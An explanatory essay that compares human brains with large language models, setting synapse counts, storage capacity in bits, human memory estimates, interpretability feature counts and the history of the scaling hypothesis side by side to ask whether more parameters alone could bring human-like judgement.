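# Learned patterns in human brains and AI models, and whether scale alone closes the gap

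## Synapses, parameters and what is being compared

A human brain and a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) both store what they have learned in the strengths of many connections. In the brain, these are synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. In the model, they are parameters, numbers that training adjusts. A brain probably has well over 100 trillion synapses, while the largest models with published sizes have between one and three trillion parameters.

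Some researchers see this gap as a reason to expect that larger models will come to judge as people do, meaning that they will decide well in cases that no rule or familiar example settles. Others think the numbers are mostly irrelevant, because brains learn differently, from much less material, and keep learning throughout life. Both groups cite the same counts of synapses and parameters, which are less certain than they look and measure different kinds of things.

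### Neurons and synapses

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons. When enough of them arrive within a short time, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the end of that fibre from the next cell. The spike releases a chemical into the gap, which makes the next cell either more or less likely to spike. Some synapses have a strong effect and others hardly any, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main way a brain stores what it learns.

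The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study that broke brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei and counted those carrying a protein typical of neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the study covered only four brains, all from men, with counts between about 79 and 95 billion. With so small a sample, the true average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion (at 95% confidence). The only other whole-brain count Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, and the true average could lie between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely considers age, sex, brain weight and laboratory error as explanations for the difference but cannot settle on any of them. So 86 billion is usable as a round number, but the data support a range of about 61 to 99 billion.

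Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for helping control movement. It has about 69 billion of them in a tenth of the brain's mass, according to BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. The cortex, the folded outer sheet on which perception, language and planning largely depend, has about 16 billion. That figure is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex whose averages are about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and some people had twice as many cortical neurons as others in the same study.

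The number of neurons is a poor measure of how much a brain can store, because neurons vary widely in how many connections they have. According to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, the most common cells in the cerebellum have a handful of synapses each, while another cerebellar type has up to 200,000. Synapses are a better unit, but they are much harder to count.

The most reliable synapse count is for the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), Tang and colleagues divided the neocortex of five young men into four regions and measured the volume of each. They estimated synapse density by counting synapses in small samples under an electron microscope, then multiplied density by volume. The average was 164 trillion synapses. Because synapses might decay between death and preservation,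 the team also tested brains from a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay lowered the density by 3.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The synapse counts of the five men had a standard deviation of 28 trillion, or about 17% of the mean. Goriely's calculation for neurons, applied to these figures, puts the true average for such men between 129 and 199 trillion. A later estimate of 150 trillion, in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, falls within that range. Another familiar figure, 7,000 synapses for each of 20 billion neocortical neurons, comes to 140 trillion, but it adds little support because BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* traces it to the same research as the 150 trillion.

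Synapse density is the least reliable part of this comparison. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one region of human cortex and cites 0.49 for another. A computer model of the whole cortex, in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, assumes 0.66 everywhere. For the same volume of tissue, the highest density gives 60% more synapses than the lowest.

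There is no direct count of synapses in the whole brain, so AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, extrapolates from the cortex. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy, so the whole brain might have 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex. Starting from 140 trillion in the cortex, that gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. People usually quote a much wider range, 100 to 1,000 trillion, but when AI Impacts looked for its origin, they found a website that gave no source. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), a mathematician's essay on what AI is doing to his profession, still gives that range and cites a source for the number of neurons but not for the number of synapses.

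### Parameters and how training sets them

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that reach it from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, and people use "parameter" and "weight" interchangeably. Weights are compared to synapses because both determine how strongly one unit affects another.

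A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights, so the first probabilities are useless. The computer then runs the model on real text and checks the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61, which falls to 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%.

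The hard part is working out which weights caused the error. The standard method, backpropagation, traces the error back from the output to each weight in turn. Suppose a toy network has one input, the number 1, and two weights in a row, 2 and 3. The input times the first weight is 2, and that times the second weight is 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1.

- Near an output of 6, the squared error changes by 2 for each unit of change in the output.
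- The output changes by 2 for each unit of change in the second weight, because the signal that reaches this weight is 2. The slope of the error for the second weight is therefore 2 × 2 = 4.
- A change in the first weight has to pass through the second weight, which multiplies it by 3. Its slope is 2 × 3 = 6.

Subtracting a hundredth of each slope from its weight changes the weights to 1.94 and 2.96. The output becomes 5.74, and the squared error falls to about 0.55. Repeating the step brings the output closer to 5.

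In a real model the computer does the same for billions of weights. It starts at the output and multiplies slopes layer by layer (the chain rule of calculus), so one backward pass gives the slope for every weight. The small downhill step is called gradient descent. Both methods are ordinary university calculus, as Mordecki remarks, but mathematicians were surprised by how well they work at enormous size.

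Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to as much text as the developer can collect. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. That is between eleven and twelve trillion words.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at performing tasks. Developers therefore train it further, in stages known together as post-training. Much of the effort now goes into one of these stages, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a complete attempt at a task, such as writing a computer program, and an automatic test or another model scores it. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This does not require a correct text to copy, but it provides less feedback than pretraining,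 which corrects the model at every token, whereas a long attempt at a task may earn a single score. Reinforcement learning of this kind changes the values of existing parameters without adding new ones, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do.

### How large the models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and figures such as five trillion parameters are guesses by outsiders. The firm numbers come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* put the previous Chinese leaders, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) also lists K3 as the largest open-weight release of its time. Two more open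 models followed in October. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Each of these models also has a much smaller count of active parameters, the ones it uses on any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference with Mixtral, an earlier Mistral model. Many of Mixtral's parameters are in blocks called experts, eight to a layer, and a small routing network picks two of the eight for each token. Mixtral therefore uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token. The amount of computation grows with the active count. The computer must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory,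 since the next token may need other experts, and as a rule of thumb the amount of knowledge a model can store grows with the total. Kimi K3 takes this design much further, picking 16 experts out of 896.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Neocortical synapses (164 trillion) per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | – | about 100 |
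| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 156 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 201 |

The ratio in the last column depends heavily on which synapse and parameter counts are used. It is 20 to 1 with 100 trillion synapses and a guessed five trillion parameters, but about 950 to 1 with 1,000 trillion synapses and Mistral Large 4. Using active parameters would push the ratio into the thousands (about 3,300 to 1 for Mistral Large 4), but that would compare everything a brain stores with the part of a model that works on one token, so comparing totals is better. "Roughly a hundred to one" is a fair shorthand for the models with published sizes, as long as nothing depends on the exact figure.

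### Why a synapse is not a parameter

Even with exact counts of synapses and parameters, we would not know how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to. While a model is in use, a parameter is a fixed multiplier, so the same input always gives the same product. A synapse's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and a burst of spikes can leave the synapse stronger or weaker for the next one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, describes a range of synapse models. Only the simplest, a static weight, resembles a parameter. In more elaborate models, the synapse's strength depends on the history of spikes.

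Synapses are also noisy. When a spike arrives, a synapse may or may not release its chemical, more or less at random. The chance of release varies from synapse to synapse, and human synapses may be more reliable than most. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review, describes wide variation between synapses, and large stocks of ready-to-release chemical in the deep layers of human cortex, which would fit high reliability. Noise limits how precisely a synapse's strength can be stored, and so how many bits one synapse can hold.

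The designers of a model decide which units connect to which, and training changes only the strengths of those connections. A brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, partly in response to experience, so its pattern of connections is itself partly learned. The range of possible patterns is large, because fewer than one in a million of the possible connections among 16 billion cortical neurons can exist at any time. A model's parameter count includes every weight in the design, even those that training has left close to zero and that do almost nothing, while a brain's synapse count includes only the connections that exist.

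These differences mostly make a synapse seem richer than a parameter, but others suggest the opposite. Two neurons often share several synapses, which may together act much like a single weight. A language model also applies the same weights at every position in a text, while a synapse stays in one place. To recognise the same edge in every part of the visual field, a brain therefore needs many copies of much the same circuit, and each copy adds to the synapse count.

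Inspecting the brain can't tell us how many parameters correspond to one synapse either, because nobody has read out the synaptic strengths in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that wiring diagrams from electron microscopy show which neurons connect, but contain little of the molecular detail that determines how strong a connection is.

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from roughly 100 trillion synapses and adjust only upward. Because a biological neuron behaves in more complicated ways than an artificial one, they suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They offer this as a hypothesis in support of a new kind of hardware, and say they do not know whether future AI will need such models. Their highest figure is a million times their lowest, which is a good indication of how imprecise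 the counting argument is. It seems safe to say that today's published models have fewer adjustable connections than a brain, but the counts do not establish how many parameters would match a brain, or whether matching it would bring human-like judgement.

### What "quantity alone" can mean

People who argue over whether quantity alone will close the gap often have different quantities in mind. Taken literally, "quantity alone" means adding parameters while holding the data and training method fixed. The comparison with synapses encourages this reading because it matches them only with parameters. One obvious difficulty with this as a plan for building better models is that new parameters start out as random numbers and become useful only through training. Wright and colleagues concede that training matters when they write that nobody would adopt hardware for 10¹⁵-parameter models if training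 such models were infeasible.

AI researchers usually take "scale alone" to mean more parameters, more data and more computation, with the same kind of network and the same task of predicting the next token. Scaling laws, the formulas that forecast a model's loss from its size and its data, describe this case. Examples in which only scale changes are rarer than one might think. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but Moonshot also made two significant changes to the architecture, according to Reuters, so any improvement in K3 cannot be attributed to size alone.

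In discussions of investment, "scale" often means anything a large budget buys, including stages of training that did not exist a few years earlier. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training, much of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's own test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 also improved in coding and cyber defence after three extra weeks of training.

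More parameters cannot explain the gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot started from the finished K3 and trained it further. Believers in large budgets can call the gain a success for scale, but those who think machines must learn in a different way can also claim it, because learning from the results of one's own attempts is different from learning to predict text.

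## How much a brain and a model have learned

The number of connections limits how much a brain or a model can learn, but it does not measure how much either has learned. Capacity (the most information the connections could hold) and content (the information experience has put there) therefore need separate estimates.

This section uses bits to measure how much a brain and a model have learned. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and log₂ N bits among N. Eight bits make a byte, and a terabyte is eight trillion bits.

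### How many bits a synapse can hold

The best-known figure comes from a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories of facts and events. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct every synapse in the block, which measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. Most of the synapses sat on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives signals. The size of a spine's head is a good guide to the strength of its synapse, and the largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

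A wide range of sizes could still be mostly random variation. To find out how precisely learning sets the size, the team looked for places where one incoming fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals and belong to the same responding cell, so learning should have made them equally strong, and any difference is noise. In 17 pairs from three rats, the two head volumes typically had a standard deviation of 8.3% of their mean. When one fibre contacted two different dendrites, the figure was 39%.

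The rest is arithmetic. Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With noise of 8.3%, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one before. The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

N = ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

People sometimes confuse the number of bits with the number of sizes. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) gives the result as 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse instead of 4.7 bits; 4.7 states would be only 2.2 bits. Yet he assumes that the brain's memory is 10¹⁵ bytes (1,000 terabytes), which is too high for the inputs he cites. Even his highest synapse count, at 4.7 bits per synapse, gives about 590 terabytes.

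The 2015 method fills the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, including stretches where there are no spines, so one very large spine can change the answer. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, shows that adding a single large spine from an earlier study raises the old method's count from 26 sizes to 39. Their new method sorts the spines by size, groups those too similar to tell apart and counts the groups. It finds 24 sizes in the original block and 25 with the extra spine. Twenty-four equally common sizes would carry 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common than others, so the figure is 4.1 bits.

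The agreement between 4.1 and 4.7 bits is weak evidence because both estimates come from the same tissue, and the later estimate of precision rests on just ten pairs. Estimates for other synapses are lower. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus, the 2015 method found about 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after researchers stimulated the incoming fibres strongly enough to cause lasting changes, it found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. So the capacity of a synapse varies with the region and with recent activity there.

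The cortex matters more than the hippocampus for a comparison with AI models, and the evidence there suggests an even lower figure. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses between cells of one type in a mouse's visual cortex (*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, 2022). The synapse sizes fitted a model with two overlapping groups, small and large, and graded variation within each. In 160 cases one cell made exactly two synapses on another, which allowed the same test of shared history. The two synapses tended to belong to the same group, but their exact sizes within the group were unrelated.

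If the graded part is noise, then by the reasoning of the hippocampus study, learning sets at most one bit at each of these synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of it is spontaneous fluctuation, but they present this as speculation. Many of their synapse pairs were far apart, on different branches of the cell, so learning local to one branch could also have made them differ. The two groups also disappear when the analysis includes all the excitatory synapses these cells receive. One bit is a plausible low estimate for the cortex, while the 4.7-bit figure comes from a different brain region in a different species.

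A synapse also holds more information than the brain can readily get out of it. Because release is so unreliable, one spike reveals little about a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that releases on one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes to average out the noise to the precision they measured. At one spike a second, that takes about 22 minutes.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same distinction for whole networks. The logarithm of the number of possible strengths is an upper limit that only an observer with direct access to the synapse could reach. A brain has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons, and in a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, the recoverable amount is only about 0.14 bits per synapse. The theory also counts the information in the choice of where to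 grow a synapse. Picking one of 1,000 possible targets takes about ten bits, more than the strength of the synapse can hold. Estimates based on size leave this information out.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

A model's capacity is easier to measure, because researchers can choose exactly what to teach it and then test how much it retains. In a 2024 paper, *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, all drawn at random from lists, so the researchers knew how many bits the collection contained. They used the models' accuracy on these facts to calculate how many bits the models had learned. The models stored around 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100 repetitions.

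Those models had well under a billion parameters, but the ratio stayed roughly constant as they grew. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens, which have no meaning or pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made a sequence of 64 tokens 704 bits long. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and better predictions make the compressed version shorter. If a 704-bit sequence shrinks to 100 bits using the model's predictions, the model has memorised 604 bits of it.

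As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. The average across the family was about 3.5 bits per parameter, with individual models between 2.9 and 3.9, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the models could memorise.

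The largest models in this experiment had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of about 50,000. The training was also unusually thorough, with a million steps on data that contained nothing else. But training may not find the best possible settings, so the measured capacity is a lower limit.

The constant depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach but used random labels instead of random sequences, so the model had to remember only an arbitrary answer for each example. Memory again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at just 0.78 bits per parameter. The paper presents its maxima as amounts the models achieved, not as limits of the architecture. Estimates from about 1 to 4 bits per parameter are defensible, depending on what the model has to store and how often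 it sees it.

Ordinary training fills this capacity differently, because there is far too much text to memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they were nearly full. After that, more data made them memorise less of each passage and predict unseen text better. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common. A full model therefore holds a mixture of quotations, facts and general rules, in proportions that are not yet known.

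### How much a person has learned

Researchers can't control what a person learns from birth, so they start from behaviour when estimating how much a person has learned. The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the classic estimate in 1986, in *How Much Do People Remember?* He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took memory tests. He counted only what they got right beyond what they could have guessed without the material, then divided by the time they had spent on it. The rates were similar across these kinds of material, at around two bits a second or less.

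Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this adds up to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Landauer also estimated how much information adults need to do what they do from memory, and got similar totals.

A memory test measures only what its questions cover. Someone who has looked at a photograph of a street may have learned something about how shadows fall on brick, which questions about the photograph won't reveal. Laboratory rates may also be too high for ordinary life, where people mostly see familiar things again. The first error would make the estimate too low and the second too high, so it is best read as an order of magnitude for memories that people can report or recognise.

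Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi made a more detailed count for language in their 2019 paper *Humans Store about 1.5 Megabytes of Information during Language Acquisition*. They added up what an English speaker must know. The sounds of the language take about 750 bits. The spoken forms of 40,000 words take about 400,000 bits, or ten per word, and knowing how common each word is takes another 80,000. Syntax takes only about 700 bits. Word meanings account for nearly all the rest, about 12 million bits. The total is about 12.5 million bits, so a child who learns all of this by age 18 averages about 1,900 bits a day.

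Word meaning is also the weakest part of the calculation. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as points in a space and calculate how precisely a learner must locate each word to tell it from its neighbours. The result depends on the assumed number of dimensions and the required precision, and their estimates for meaning range from about half a million bits to 40 million. Their low figure for syntax also depends on which alternatives they assume a learner has to choose between. Even 40 million bits is only five megabytes, a small part of Landauer's total.

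In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of how fast people can act on information, from typing and speaking to video games and memory contests. A skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces around ten bits a second. Most of the other activities had similar rates, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

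If people can store information no faster than they can act on it, they learn at most ten bits a second. Thirty years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, is about 630 million seconds, so they could learn at most 6.3 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

But the rate describes deliberate behaviour, and the measurements don't show that memory is limited to the same speed. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in a 2025 paper, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, that the estimate leaves out what the nervous system does without conscious thought. While the typist chooses letters, her brain also controls dozens of muscles and keeps correcting her posture.

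Every estimate in this group leaves out perceptual and motor skills. Riding a bicycle, catching a ball, following speech in a noisy room and recognising a chair from an unfamiliar angle all depend partly on learning, and tests of remembered facts don't measure that learning. These skills could take up far more of the brain than everything Landauer counted, but there is no accepted way to measure them in bits.

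### Capacity and content side by side

The table applies these rates to the neocortex and to Mistral Large 4.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the neocortex | 164 trillion × 4.7 bits | 96 terabytes | Weak: the bits per synapse come from a few pairs in rat hippocampus. At one bit each, the result is about 20 terabytes. |
| Capacity of the model | 1.05 trillion × 3.6 bits | 0.47 terabytes | Moderate: careful measurements, but on models about 50,000 times smaller. At 0.78 bits, the result is 0.1 terabytes. |
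| Most facts the model could store | 1.05 trillion × 2 bits | 0.26 terabytes | An upper limit: it assumes about 1,000 repetitions of every fact. |
| A person's learning over 30 years | 630 million seconds × 10 bits | 0.8 gigabytes | A ceiling only if memory is no faster than deliberate action. It omits skills. |
| A person's lifetime memories | Landauer's estimate | about 0.1 gigabytes | Good to perhaps a factor of ten, for memories that tests can detect. |

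The brain's capacity is about 200 times the model's. This ratio favors the brain, because the brain's figure measures what an observer could read from its synapses, while the model's measures what researchers recovered from its output. The 16-bit number that stores each parameter is more comparable to the size of a synapse. Counting all 16 bits gives the model 2.1 terabytes and reduces the ratio to 46 to 1. If we compare recoverable memory instead, the Hopfield figure of 0.14 bits per synapse gives the neocortex about 2.9 terabytes, six times what researchers recovered from the model. The brain's lead therefore ranges from about 6 to 200 times, depending on the assumptions. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would cut each of these ratios to about a third.

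There is also reason for caution about the model's row, because Morris and colleagues tested models that use all their parameters for every token, while Mistral Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each one. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this sparse design on small models and found that it reduced storage only slightly.

A large model has probably learned more content than a person, at least for facts. Few facts appear 1,000 times in a model's training text, so a real model will fall well short of 0.26 terabytes, and much of its space goes to grammar, programming and other general skills. But even if facts fill only a hundredth of that limit, they amount to 2.6 gigabytes, more than three times the ten-bits-a-second ceiling and about 20 times Landauer's estimate. The breadth of what large models can answer also suggests that they hold more facts, since few people, if any, know the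 basics of tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar. It is unclear whether a model has learned more in total, because the human figures leave out the skills that may matter most.

By these estimates, a person has between 26,000 and 164,000 neocortical synapses for every bit that a memory test or an action reveals, while a model needs as little as half a parameter per bit. Landauer speculated that the brain's large surplus of hardware might be what lets people retrieve and combine facts so flexibly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, attributes the difference to brains having many connections and little experience, while models have few connections and a lot of experience.

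### Counting patterns in people

Bits are an awkward measure of expertise. A chess master's knowledge seems to consist of patterns she recognises, such as a castled king with its pawns in place, and psychologists have tried to count these patterns directly.

Chess masters who look at a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory, while beginners manage only a few. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that did the same task using a stored list of chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces. With more chunks, it could put back more pieces. Simon and Gilmartin extended this trend to the performance of masters and estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

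Fernand Gobet and Simon returned to the question in 1996, after critics had argued that the number was much too high. They said that if players recognise a formation anywhere on the board, the program was wrong to count it again for each location. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing players mirror images of positions, which keep the relations between the pieces but change their squares. Players recalled these less well, which suggests that they store formations at particular locations. Gobet and Simon also compared the players' recall with their new simulation, and the results supported a total of about 50,000. That number still depends on the assumption that the program remembers as people do.

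Vocabulary is easier to test. In their 2016 paper *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Marc Brysbaert and colleagues combined earlier research with a very large online test to estimate that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 lemmas, or dictionary headwords. The lowest 5% know about 27,000 and the highest 5% about 52,000. Between 20 and 60, people learn roughly one more every two days. But "knowing" a word can mean only recognising that it exists, and the count depends on what qualifies as a word. The 42,000 lemmas belong to just 11,100 word families, which group words like "happy" and "happiness" because someone who knows the first hardly has to learn the second separately.

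People can remember thousands of pictures after very little study. In 1973, Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over several days, then showed them pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. They were right 83% of the time. Guessing alone would get half the pairs right, so 83% corresponds to remembering about two thirds of the pictures, or 6,600.

A vague impression might be enough to pass this test, so in 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues made it harder. Their participants saw 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, and some of the later pairs showed the same object in two different states, such as a cabinet with its door open or closed. Participants still chose correctly on 87% of those pairs, so they had kept a good deal of detail. Neither experiment found a limit or showed how many pictures people would remember years later.

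In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 300 million pattern recognisers, a figure people often repeat as if it were a count. He started with half a million cortical columns, small cylinders of tissue with about 60,000 neurons each, which makes 30 billion neurons. He then assumed that about 100 neurons form one recogniser. With the more recent count of 16 billion neurons, the same calculation gives 160 million. The figure of 100 is a guess, and no one has identified a unit of that size that recognises one pattern. Kurzweil also expected the brain to keep many copies of each pattern, so even by his account a person knows far fewer than 300 million different patterns.

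### Counting features in a model

A model's learned patterns are hard to count, even though its internals are open to inspection, because single units rarely stand for single concepts. One unit may respond to Korean text, DNA sequences and certain legal phrases, because the model has more concepts to represent than units and spreads each concept over many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them again. At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a vector x. They train a second, much smaller network to rebuild x from a large dictionary of fixed directions:

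x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises or limits the number of directions in use, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Each direction is a candidate feature. To find out what it stands for, researchers read the passages where it is strongest. They can also raise or lower its value and see how the model's output changes.

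The researcher has to choose m, the number of directions, before training starts. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. It found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for errors in computer code. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active on a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million working features.

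Even the largest dictionary missed much of what the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in that dictionary. A feature for a rare topic is worth including only when a dictionary has directions to spare, so larger dictionaries cover rarer topics. They also split topics that smaller ones represent with a single feature. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, and the largest had 11.

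Also in 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. That year Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its small Gemma 2 models. Together they have over 30 million features, but this total counts a concept more than once if it appears in several layers. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a related tool with 30 million features. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their numbers of features within limits on computation, so the figures don't show that GPT-4 has about half as many concepts as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

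In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether the count settles once the dictionary is large enough. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed entirely. But when the team applied a second sparse autoencoder to the features themselves, many split into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, Germany and fame. Whether that is one learned pattern or several depends on the tool, much as the number of chunks a chess master knows depends on whether the same pawn formation on two sides of the board counts as one chunk or two.

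## The case that more scale is enough

People who think scale is enough expect a simple learning method to acquire whatever a task requires if the network, the data and the computation are large enough. If they are right, nobody has to work out what good judgement consists of and build it into a machine. The best-known versions of this argument are older than ChatGPT and differ on what has to be scaled up.

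### Sutton, Gwern and Amodei

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the historical case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their programs, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes theirs. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, the methods that can use more of it eventually do better.

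Sutton recommends two ways of using computation, search and learning, and learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. He never mentions the number of parameters, though people often cite his essay in support of bigger models.

The most direct argument that scale is enough followed the release of GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept much the same design as GPT-2 but made the model 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had trained it to do that. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the same year, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took this as support for the idea that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on varied data. He contrasted this with a weaker hypothesis, which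 he attributed to Google DeepMind, that large amounts of computation are necessary but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of what a mammal's brain does.

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had made a similar argument in 2017 in an internal OpenAI memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI never published it, but Kevin Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* quotes its central analogy. The only way to make a snowflake is to set up the right conditions in a chamber and wait, because nobody can assemble one from slivers of ice with tweezers. The training target corresponds to the laws of physics, computation to the raw material, parameters to the size of the chamber, and experience to the waiting time.

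In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he still held the same hypothesis. He recalled seven things that matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. The parameter count is not a separate item on this list, so even the people best known for believing in scale give little support to the narrow reading of "quantity alone", in which only the parameter count grows.

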